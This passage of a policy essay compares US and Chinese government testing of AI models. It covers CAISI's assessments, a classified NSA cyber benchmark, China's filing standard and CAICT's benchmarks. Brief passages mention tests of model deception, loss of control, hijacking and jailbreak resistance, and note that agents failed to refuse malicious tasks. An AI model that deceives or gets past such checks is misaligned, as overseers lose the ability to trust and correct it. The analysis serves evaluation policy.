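A tester can also lower a rival model's scores by setting it up carelessly. CAISI guarded against this by using the developers' recommended settings and first reproducing some of their published scores. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's prompt on the mathematics tests; without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. These checks make it unlikely that faulty setup explains the main results, but they provide less assurance about long agent tasks, where limits on computing can matter more.

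The private tests are harder to defend, since DeepSeek can't inspect PortBench and dispute its questions. CAISI says in response that it chose its full set of benchmarks before seeing the results. That prevents the results from influencing which benchmarks count towards the overall score, but individual charts can still show only some of them. One chart in the DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment shows the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported beside benchmarks on which it lagged. Someone who saw only that chart might conclude that DeepSeek had hidden every test on which it did worse, but CAISI's full set also included mathematics tests on which DeepSeek matched or beat Opus 4.6.

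The gap in months is less precise than it looks. CAISI's version of item response theory gives each model a single overall ability score. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% on one mathematics test and about 32% on capture-the-flag problems, so a single score describes neither skill very well. CAISI also changed its benchmarks between reports. The DeepSeek assessment gave a fifth of the weight to abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek was far behind, but the GLM-5.2 assessment had no such test. The fall from eight months to six could therefore reflect a better model, different benchmarks or both.

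It is reasonable to suspect political bias, because the agency that runs the tests also has to promote American technology. The later reports do not read like propaganda, though. They no longer measure Communist Party narratives, and they include findings that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. The remaining bias is mostly in which models CAISI chooses to cover. It publishes its fullest reports when a Chinese model comes out, while its agreements keep much of what it learns about American models private.

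CAISI's reports allow public comparison of American models because it uses them as a baseline for assessing Chinese ones. In its GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 scored about 22 points higher than Opus 4.8 on capture-the-flag problems and 6 points lower on software repair. A buyer could use those figures to choose between the two, so American developers have a commercial reason to care about tests that CAISI designed for comparing them with China. That reason is stronger for the abilities they sell than for safeguards that customers may find inconvenient.

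## The US classified cyber benchmark: can a secret test steer developers?

CAISI's published scores can influence developers because customers and rivals read them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The benchmark is classified, so hardly anyone outside government would be able to read it. The order gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

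### What the order set up

The White House assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and gave them 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but did not need its agreement.

Their first task was to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, or only decides which models have crossed it. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

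Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

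The section rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers still can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. A company can refuse to give the NSA early access, but once the model is on sale, the NSA can presumably test it like any other customer.

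The order calls for a measure of what a model can do and does not mention how well its safeguards prevent misuse. A high score is therefore not a failure, and a developer that improves its score gets more government attention. Some companies might welcome the designation as proof that their model is among the most capable, while others might avoid it because it could delay a launch.

### From the order to the withheld documents

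The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish again, arguing that public findings help both developers and the outside groups that write benchmarks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

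The government was already restricting models by other means. The mid-June directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 was an export control order that also covered Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Hours after OpenAI said it had agreed, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

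The voluntary framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, and three days later officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely on memory, an Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

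Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government first released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. The nonprofit then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce the key documents anyway.

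The government did have to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete, so officials were already approving recipients while still writing the rules.

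The government's reasons for withholding the framework are harder to follow. One is an exemption for classified national security information, but in August The Next Web reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the framework was unclassified but private. Either that report was wrong or the government classified the framework later. A seven-page document also seems unlikely to contain many details that would help a hacker.

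### What CAISI kept publishing

CAISI kept publishing after the reported pause. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and then published on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Besides the draft on uplift studies, NIST lists new guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

All three model assessments were of Chinese models, although NIST describes the centre's remit as covering both "U.S. and adversary" systems. The pause may have changed less than its critics feared. The CAISI assessments on NIST's list from before June were also of Chinese models, and the last pre-release test listed dates from when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute.

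American models still appeared as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report named them, but two weeks later the written findings on Kimi K3 referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which is less useful. The Kimi K3 assessment was quick and preliminary, so the change may have nothing to do with the White House.

CAISI also had trouble keeping a leader. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about this in August. According to Khanna (2026), the administration removed one head after four days in April, and his successor resigned in July after three months. Khanna also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

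The public can now learn more from the US government about the hacking abilities of Chinese models than about those of American ones. The secret framework covers nearly the opposite set of models. It excludes open models, although officials told companies they might add them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. All three of the Chinese models CAISI assessed after June are open.

### Hiding the questions, the method, the threshold and the result

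Most people in this dispute accept that some secrecy makes sense. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction is useful, and dividing "how the program works" further also helps, because the case for secrecy is different for the method, the threshold and the result.

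The case for keeping the questions secret is strong. A question might contain a working attack on software that people still use. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data.

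Publishing a test's method is much safer than publishing its questions. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 described a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks, an attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. These details let readers judge the result without telling an attacker how to break into a real company. UK AISI and CAISI also warned that their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark. The NSA could publish a similar description without revealing any questions.

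Secrecy about the method also makes mistakes harder to find, because far fewer people can check the work of the NSA's experts, however good they may be. Suppose the classified benchmark has 40 tasks and a threshold of 50%, but a faulty set-up makes four of the tasks impossible. A model that can solve 55% of the working tasks would score 49.5% on average and would often avoid the designation. The international joint exercises showed that this kind of mistake is fairly common.

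The threshold is a harder case, because knowing it lets a developer plan its security and launch date. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the American law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that the criteria will not go through the public comment process that usually accompanies federal standards. This matters most to companies that were not at the August meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they could face a complicated choice over joining a scheme whose terms they hadn't seen.

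Customers and competitors can't react to a secret result, so its influence depends on how the developer reacts. Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models did, though employees without security clearance may not. Those employees could include the engineers who train the models, so a company might know that its model is covered without being able to tell the people who could act on it.

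### Aiming at a target that developers can't see

Developers can train for the ability a secret benchmark tests, even though critics are right that they can't train for a benchmark they have never seen. If the NSA tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, a developer can use ExploitBench, the public benchmark that CAISI used, as a rough guide, but can't work out where the threshold lies.

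One benefit of that uncertainty is that it makes it harder for a company to avoid the designation by weakening its model slightly. A company that knows the threshold is 50% can reduce the model's hacking skills until it scores 49%. But if the company knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a model at 49% still has a 45% chance of being covered. To be safe, the company would have to get the score below 40%, which might damage the programming skills that customers pay for. Most developers would probably accept the designation instead.

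Developers could narrow the range of possible thresholds over time, because the framework lets them ask about models in development. If a company's own tests track the NSA's closely, one answer about a model near the middle of the range could cut it in half. But companies finish only a few leading models a year, and the NSA can move the threshold at any time.

The American insurers' roof tests use secrecy better. Manufacturers know what the test measures and how the institute scores it, but the institute chooses the side at random so that they can't cheat by preparing only that side. An AI tester could likewise publish the skills it measures, the conditions and the scoring rule, and keep the tasks secret. It would have to decide separately whether to publish the threshold, since doing so makes planning easier but also helps a company that wants to stay just below it.

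There is no public evidence so far that the classified benchmark has changed how any company trains its models. The government did influence what companies released, but it did so by restricting the Anthropic models through export controls and GPT-5.6 through a direct request, both before the framework was complete. According to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, Protect Democracy's complaint describes the arrangement as a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The order's ban on licensing counts against that description, though a request from a government that has just imposed export controls on a competitor is hard to refuse. If developers cooperate for that reason, officials may use the benchmark mainly to decide when to make such a request.

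### One agency that sets and judges the standard

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), it argued that this weakens the scheme because nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch errors.

The objection slightly overstates what is in the order, which has three bodies design the benchmark and requires the director to consult others. But officials who are only consulted can't overrule a decision. The NSA also has an interest in a lower threshold, because it wants access to as many models as possible and a lower threshold would bring more of them into the scheme.

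However, it is not unusual for the same organisation to set a standard and judge whether developers meet it. NIST did both for face recognition, but developers and critics could check its work because it published the method and the results. Secrecy weakens this arrangement, so a government could answer much of the objection by publishing more.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using independent assessors where publication is impossible. The Defense Department would choose them from the federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term work for government agencies. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their outside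 work is restricted. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. There are currently no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the proposal would have NIST publish them.

These centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. The Federation of American Scientists counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, and those relationships would save time. But a centre that relies on the Defense Department for contracts may be reluctant to report that the NSA, which is part of that department, has set its threshold badly. It would probably be better at finding broken tasks than at challenging policy. Developers and the public would also know no more about the method than before, because the proposal calls for publishing criteria only for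 the partners.

The Federation of American Scientists admits that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. The time could still be a problem. If the NSA needed two weeks to test a model and an assessor needed another two to repeat the work, they would use 28 of the 30 days. They could work at the same time, but that would require twice the computing power and give a second organisation access to an unreleased model, creating another chance of a leak.

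It would take less work for an assessor to check the benchmark before any model arrives, which would use none of the 30 days, and then repeat only a sample of each test. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and 20 are faulty. An assessor that examined 20 tasks at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty task, and finding one would justify checking the rest.

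## China: required pre-launch tests and state-backed benchmarks

China's main test of generative AI has public rules, whereas the American classified benchmark keeps its rules secret and is not required by law. A company in China must satisfy the regulator before it can properly launch a chatbot for general use, which makes China the best place to study the effects of a required test. State-backed institutes also run voluntary tests, some of which cover dangers the required test omits.

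### What the filing test covers

National standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots and image generators open to the public. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but it has force because it supports filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

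The 31 risks in the standard fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy. The remaining two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services that need higher standards, such as those providing medical or financial information.

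Each company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

A company also needs two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, to test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains harmless questions it should answer, on 13 subjects including China's political system, its history, its "heroic martyrs", gender and health. Without the harmless questions, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all. A model built for one field may skip irrelevant subjects, but the company must then move them to the bank of questions to refuse, so a medical chatbot might have to decline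 a question about the Qing dynasty.

The assessment also covers training data, which is unusual for a government test. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After the company filters its data, an assessor checks at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates it weekly. According to CSET, it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive industry.

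### One assessment, worked through

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot that works only in Chinese. Under the standard's reference method, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and judges the answers by hand. Software judges the answers to another random draw of at least 1,000. The assessor then takes at least 300 questions from each of the refusal banks.

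| Check | Questions | Needed to pass | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 921 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 934 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 288 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 300 | At most 15 | 19 |

The chatbot fails because it refused four harmless questions too many, and its good results on the other checks can't make up for that. The company could make it more willing to answer everything, but the chatbot would then fail if it answered more than three additional questions that it should have refused. A longer list of banned words would not help, because a filter that blocks every mention of the People's Republic would stop a child asking when the state was founded as well as a request for a leaflet calling for its overthrow. The company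 has to train the model, or a separate classifier, to tell these requests apart.

A model with error rates just under the 5% limits can still fail by chance. If it wrongly refuses 4% of harmless questions on average, it will refuse more than 15 out of 300 about 15% of the time, assuming each question is an independent draw. If it also wrongly answers 4% of the questions it should refuse, it will fail at least one of the two checks more than a quarter of the time. A careful company would therefore aim for error rates well below 5%.

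The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model could fail completely on one risk, such as terrorism, and still pass if it did well on the others. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 would contribute about 25 to a sample of 1,000, and a model that gave unacceptable answers to all of them would lose only about 2.5 percentage points.

The pass mark could still change how companies train their models. The standard applies it to "model-generated content", which it defines as what the model produces before any further processing. If assessors follow this definition, a company can't reach 90% by adding a filter that deletes bad answers.

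### What regulators add

A company that writes its own test questions can tune its model to them. The standard suggests using a bank of safety questions to optimise the model and then retesting it, and it has no rule keeping those questions out of the final assessment. The scores would mean little if filing ended with the company's own report.

Officials also try the models themselves. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. The company submits its self-assessment, blocked keywords and test questions, and gives provincial officials accounts to use the model before launch. If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and they try it again, sometimes for several rounds. Officials do not publish their questions,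 so this step works like a held-out test. It probably influences the model more than the company's own test does.

Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that officials concentrate on content control. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or simply forwarded documents to the national office, and practice may have differed between provinces. The national standard came later and may have made the process more consistent.

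Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. For public chatbots, the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing fit Sheehan's description better. Nobody outside government can calculate a failure rate, because the CAC lists only successful filings and a company that falls short can keep trying.

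### Whether the test changes the models

Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives a total of 302 services that had completed filing by the end of 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Applications that call a model somebody else has filed go through a simpler registration with a local office, and their number rose from 105 to 955 in the same period. A developer that changes its model to pass the required tests can therefore affect many products besides its own.

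These figures measure how many services the system reaches, but not how thoroughly officials test each one. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, more than two a day. In 2024, when the total was much smaller, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up. Provincial offices share the work, but some services probably get only a brief examination.

The best evidence about the models' behaviour comes from Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the questions in up to 100 separate conversations per model. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

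Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether Chinese models refuse more often only because they learned from a censored internet. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive subjects, so weak technology probably doesn't explain most of the gap. A company whose models had to refuse forbidden questions and answer ordinary ones would aim for roughly this pattern.

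ChatGLM is the most suggestive case because Pan and Xu tested a version released before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. It refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards, while American models hardly changed. But it is only one model, and its university background might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

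Their study is also too early to show the effect of the 2025 standard and is better evidence about the censorship rules and the filing system as a whole. The limit on refusals is older than the national standard. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* described an earlier quasi-national version with the same 5% limit. That report relied on staff at groups that help companies through the tests, who said the CAC had begun limiting how many questions a model could decline.

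A limit on refusals may encourage evasive or invented answers, since neither counts as a refusal. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model's output identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. An assessor who counted only refusals would miss these answers, though some may be ordinary mistakes and nobody has shown that the refusal limit caused them.

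Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reported that much of it disappeared when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers. Companies had evidently added it to the service after training. *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* (Asia Business Daily, 2024) cited foreign press reports that some companies, including Moonshot, blocked all content about President Xi to avoid trouble.

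The CAC also reported, in an account of a 2025 enforcement campaign quoted by Pan and Xu, that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages. It said two other companies had improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content. The regulator has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, and the campaign was separate from the filing test. Still, this account is some of the most direct evidence from any of the four systems that a state has changed how a company prepares its training data.

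The changes don't seem to have prevented Chinese models from competing. Woo reported that the models scored well in international rankings while avoiding forbidden subjects. He also reported that researchers found they produced less violence and pornography than American models by some measures. But Sheehan told him that users could more easily trick the Chinese models into giving dangerous information in English.

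### Firms that coach developers

A small industry of specialised agencies helps companies prepare for filing. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, compares them to test-prep services. It describes the assessment as a 2,000-question exam, although 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank that the company itself writes. The databases companies use in practice may be much larger; ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, also citing the Journal, puts them at 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

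ChinaTalk's reporter posed as a student startup that had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and asked sellers on the shopping site Taobao for help with filing. The sellers quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One offered to write the documents in 15 working days, expected a review of about four months, and promised a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. The startup would have had to optimise the model on its own. Companies at this end of the market therefore mostly buy paperwork, which could help them through filing without improving the model.

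Larger firms offer more services. RealAI tests how models cope with deliberate attacks, and BotSmart sells tests of "ideological alignment" that use its own model to judge other models' answers. CSET lists RealAI among the organisations that drafted the national standard, so it had a part in writing the test that it sells help with. Several developers, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are also on the list.

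Coaching doesn't necessarily make the test meaningless, because a consultant who teaches a startup to write good harmless questions could leave its users with a more helpful chatbot. The same consultant could also teach the startup which phrases officials like to see. The officials' unpublished questions are the main protection against this, but sellers of coaching imply that they know how the review works and where applications usually fail.

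The fees are trivial for a large developer. For a small one, delay may be a bigger problem than the fees. ChinaTalk reports that reviews take two to five months and that a failed application can delay launch for up to a year. A small developer can save work by building on an open Chinese model that has already passed. It may also recover some of its costs, because many cities and districts offer grants or cheap computing to companies that file. These benefits give companies a financial reason to file as well as a legal one, but the grants are often competitive and small startups can't count on them.

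### CAICT's benchmark and its anonymous results

Companies that want to test for other dangers can turn to CAICT, the research and testing institute under the industry ministry. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits participants with the help of an industry alliance. Taking part is voluntary. A company might do it because a good result is useful in advertising, but it can legally launch a model without one.

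In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding noted that the first round tested models for an appetite for power and any inclination against humanity. By the end of 2024, CAICT was testing nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and seven language models against attacks such as hidden malicious instructions. It did not attach scores to named companies. The results published for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports a hallucination test in which all 15 models had rates above 10%.

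Ding later found that he had missed one set of results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2025 safety assessment of models that write code. CAICT graded 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

Ding observed that CAICT had anonymised most of its reported results. In this assessment, eleven models received medium or high grades. Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models between them, so at least five of the eleven must have been Qwen models, but a company choosing a coding assistant cannot tell which ones. Because the results are anonymous, these developers avoid the public comparison that face recognition companies faced when NIST published results by name.

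The 2026 programme offers companies more in return for taking part. CAICT invited them to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests cover the safety of coding models and of smartphones with AI functions, and how much of its coding an AI system does autonomously. Companies can use certificates to advertise good results, while anonymity protects them from embarrassment if they fail. Companies with weak models may also stay away, so even a long list of certificates would be weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

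In February 2026, CAICT greatly expanded the benchmark's planned scope. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that version 2.0 added "frontier safety", which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for AI agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of this list. CAICT has said which frontier risks it considers important, but developers have little reason yet to train for tests it has not scheduled.

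### OpenCompass, FlagEval and AISBench

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute, runs OpenCompass, which combines testing software with a collection of benchmarks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, reports that OpenCompass covers hundreds of language and multimodal benchmarks and can test both open and proprietary models. OpenCompass is probably the closest Chinese equivalent to Britain's Inspect, with the important addition of public leaderboards that name the models.

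OpenCompass's large collection includes at least one neglected test, Flames, which the laboratory developed with Fudan University to measure whether models' answers match human values. When Ding checked in 2025, the benchmark's code had not changed since December 2023 and its leaderboard still had results from that time. Developers therefore could not have raised their position by improving their models.

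The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit that the city and the science ministry helped establish, runs FlagEval, which ranks Chinese and foreign models by name, mainly on their abilities. AISBench comes from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is under the industry ministry and is listed first among the drafters of the filing standard. AISBench first measured the performance of AI chips and servers. Its free tool for testing models builds on OpenCompass, which has therefore spread to another state-backed system, much as Inspect spread among Western governments.

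Developers often prefer other tests to the official ones. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) found that DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba's Qwen team and others regularly reported results on C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese-language benchmarks that seem to come from university researchers. Both include questions about how to discuss China's political system correctly, and the companies all claimed scores in the 80s or 90s. The benchmarks evidently became common without an official sponsor, and no regulator had to require them.

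| Test | State's role | Who takes part | Are results named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing assessment | Regulator requires it | Companies launching public services | Successful filings only |
| CAICT AI Safety Benchmark | Institute under the industry ministry runs it | Companies that register | Mostly anonymous |
| OpenCompass | Government-supported laboratory runs it | Developers and researchers; the laboratory tests public models | Yes, on leaderboards |
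| FlagEval | State-backed nonprofit runs it | Chinese and foreign models that BAAI chooses or receives | Yes, on leaderboards |
| AISBench | Institute under the industry ministry leads it | Hardware makers and users of the free tool | Users can keep their results private |
| Industry ministry's 2026 benchmark | Ministry-led research centre is building it | Companies and experts who apply | None at launch |

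### Shanghai AI Laboratory as builder and judge

Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds large models, including the InternLM language models and the InternVL models for images and text. Graylin and colleagues see this as an advantage because people who train models know how safety training affects other abilities, how a benchmark's questions leak into training data and how a small setting can change a score. An evaluator that only sends questions to a finished product would find some of these problems hard to detect.

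The same experience makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies it might judge. Alibaba would have good reason to hesitate before giving the laboratory an unreleased model, because its researchers could learn from it. The laboratory also chooses the benchmarks in OpenCompass, and it could favour skills its models are good at without altering any scores. Rerunning the open parts of OpenCompass helps outsiders find mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the laboratory chose the right tests.

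The conflict of interest would matter more if the laboratory could block a product. According to Graylin and colleagues, there is little public evidence that it can demand early access to other companies' models, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. But the laboratory's influence over the rules is growing. In March 2026 TC260, the committee responsible for the filing standard, set up an AI safety working group chaired by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. AI Safety in China reports that the vice-chairs include people from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute. At the first meeting Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore mutual recognition of test results between countries.

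### A new industry benchmark and measurement standards

The industry ministry started building another benchmark in summer 2026. One of its research centres argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of complex safety governance and asked companies and experts to help, the South China Morning Post reported. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. This looks very much like the list in the filing standard, which the same research centre helped draft.

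If the lists are the same, the ministry could give companies a common set of questions to replace the ones each company now writes for itself. Scores would be easier to compare, but a mistake in the questions would affect every company, and companies would know more precisely what to train for. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks, including tests of jailbreaks. The companies that help build the benchmark may be among the first tested on it.

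*China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality* (Li, 2026) reported in May that China was establishing national standards for measuring AI performance and building dedicated metrology centres. Metrology is the science of measurement. A metrology centre keeps trusted references and checks instruments, such as thermometers, against them. The nearest equivalents for AI would be reference datasets, fixed test conditions and agreed ways of stating uncertainty.

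The plan covers 14 sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing and transport. A hospital comparing two systems that read X-rays would benefit considerably if both suppliers had to measure accuracy the same way, on patients like its own. The British, American and Singaporean testers had no such agreement in 2024, when they got three different scores from one model.

A measurement standard specifies how to test, but someone else usually decides what score is good enough. Its influence on developers will depend on whether regulators and buyers in those 14 sectors adopt it. Local governments are also adding their own facilities. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* describes a new centre in the west of the city that will test AI security, assess risks and help develop standards.

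### Frontier risks outside the required test

The filing standard's list of 31 risks does not name cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception or loss of control. Some requests for help with weapons might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but a company can build a complete question bank without asking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. CAICT's version 2.0 covers these subjects, but companies do not have to take that test.

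People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers generally treated safety as a compliance matter and already found the rules burdensome. ChinaTalk adds that leading Chinese companies' weak results on tests of dangerous misuse had drawn little response from the authorities. CAISI later found gaps in the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 against cyber misuse. The effort model would predict this neglect if work on political content competes with work on frontier risks.

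Another explanation, which Chinese developers gave Graylin and colleagues, is that American export controls leave them too little computing power for testing. This may be partly true, but the developers also have an interest in saying so because they want more chips, and they do find the resources to prepare for filing.

CAICT's results for early 2026 show the same unevenness. The AI agents it tested, which run on devices such as phones, rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Chinese companies have had to control harmful content for years, while the filing standard does not test what an agent does with a user's files or bank account. The difference in results may reflect these requirements, but agents' actions are also harder to make safe than chatbots' answers, and American developers have had trouble with them too.

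Some companies test for frontier risks without being ordered to. Zhipu says it uses a service from the technology company NetEase to check for dangerous capabilities before release. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in February 2026, through the alliance that works with CAICT. Researchers in Beijing have built ForesightSafety Bench, which covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. China still has no public counterpart to UK AISI that tests leading models for these dangers within a single organisation. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of separate organisations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called its creation pivotal for the country's governance of frontier AI.

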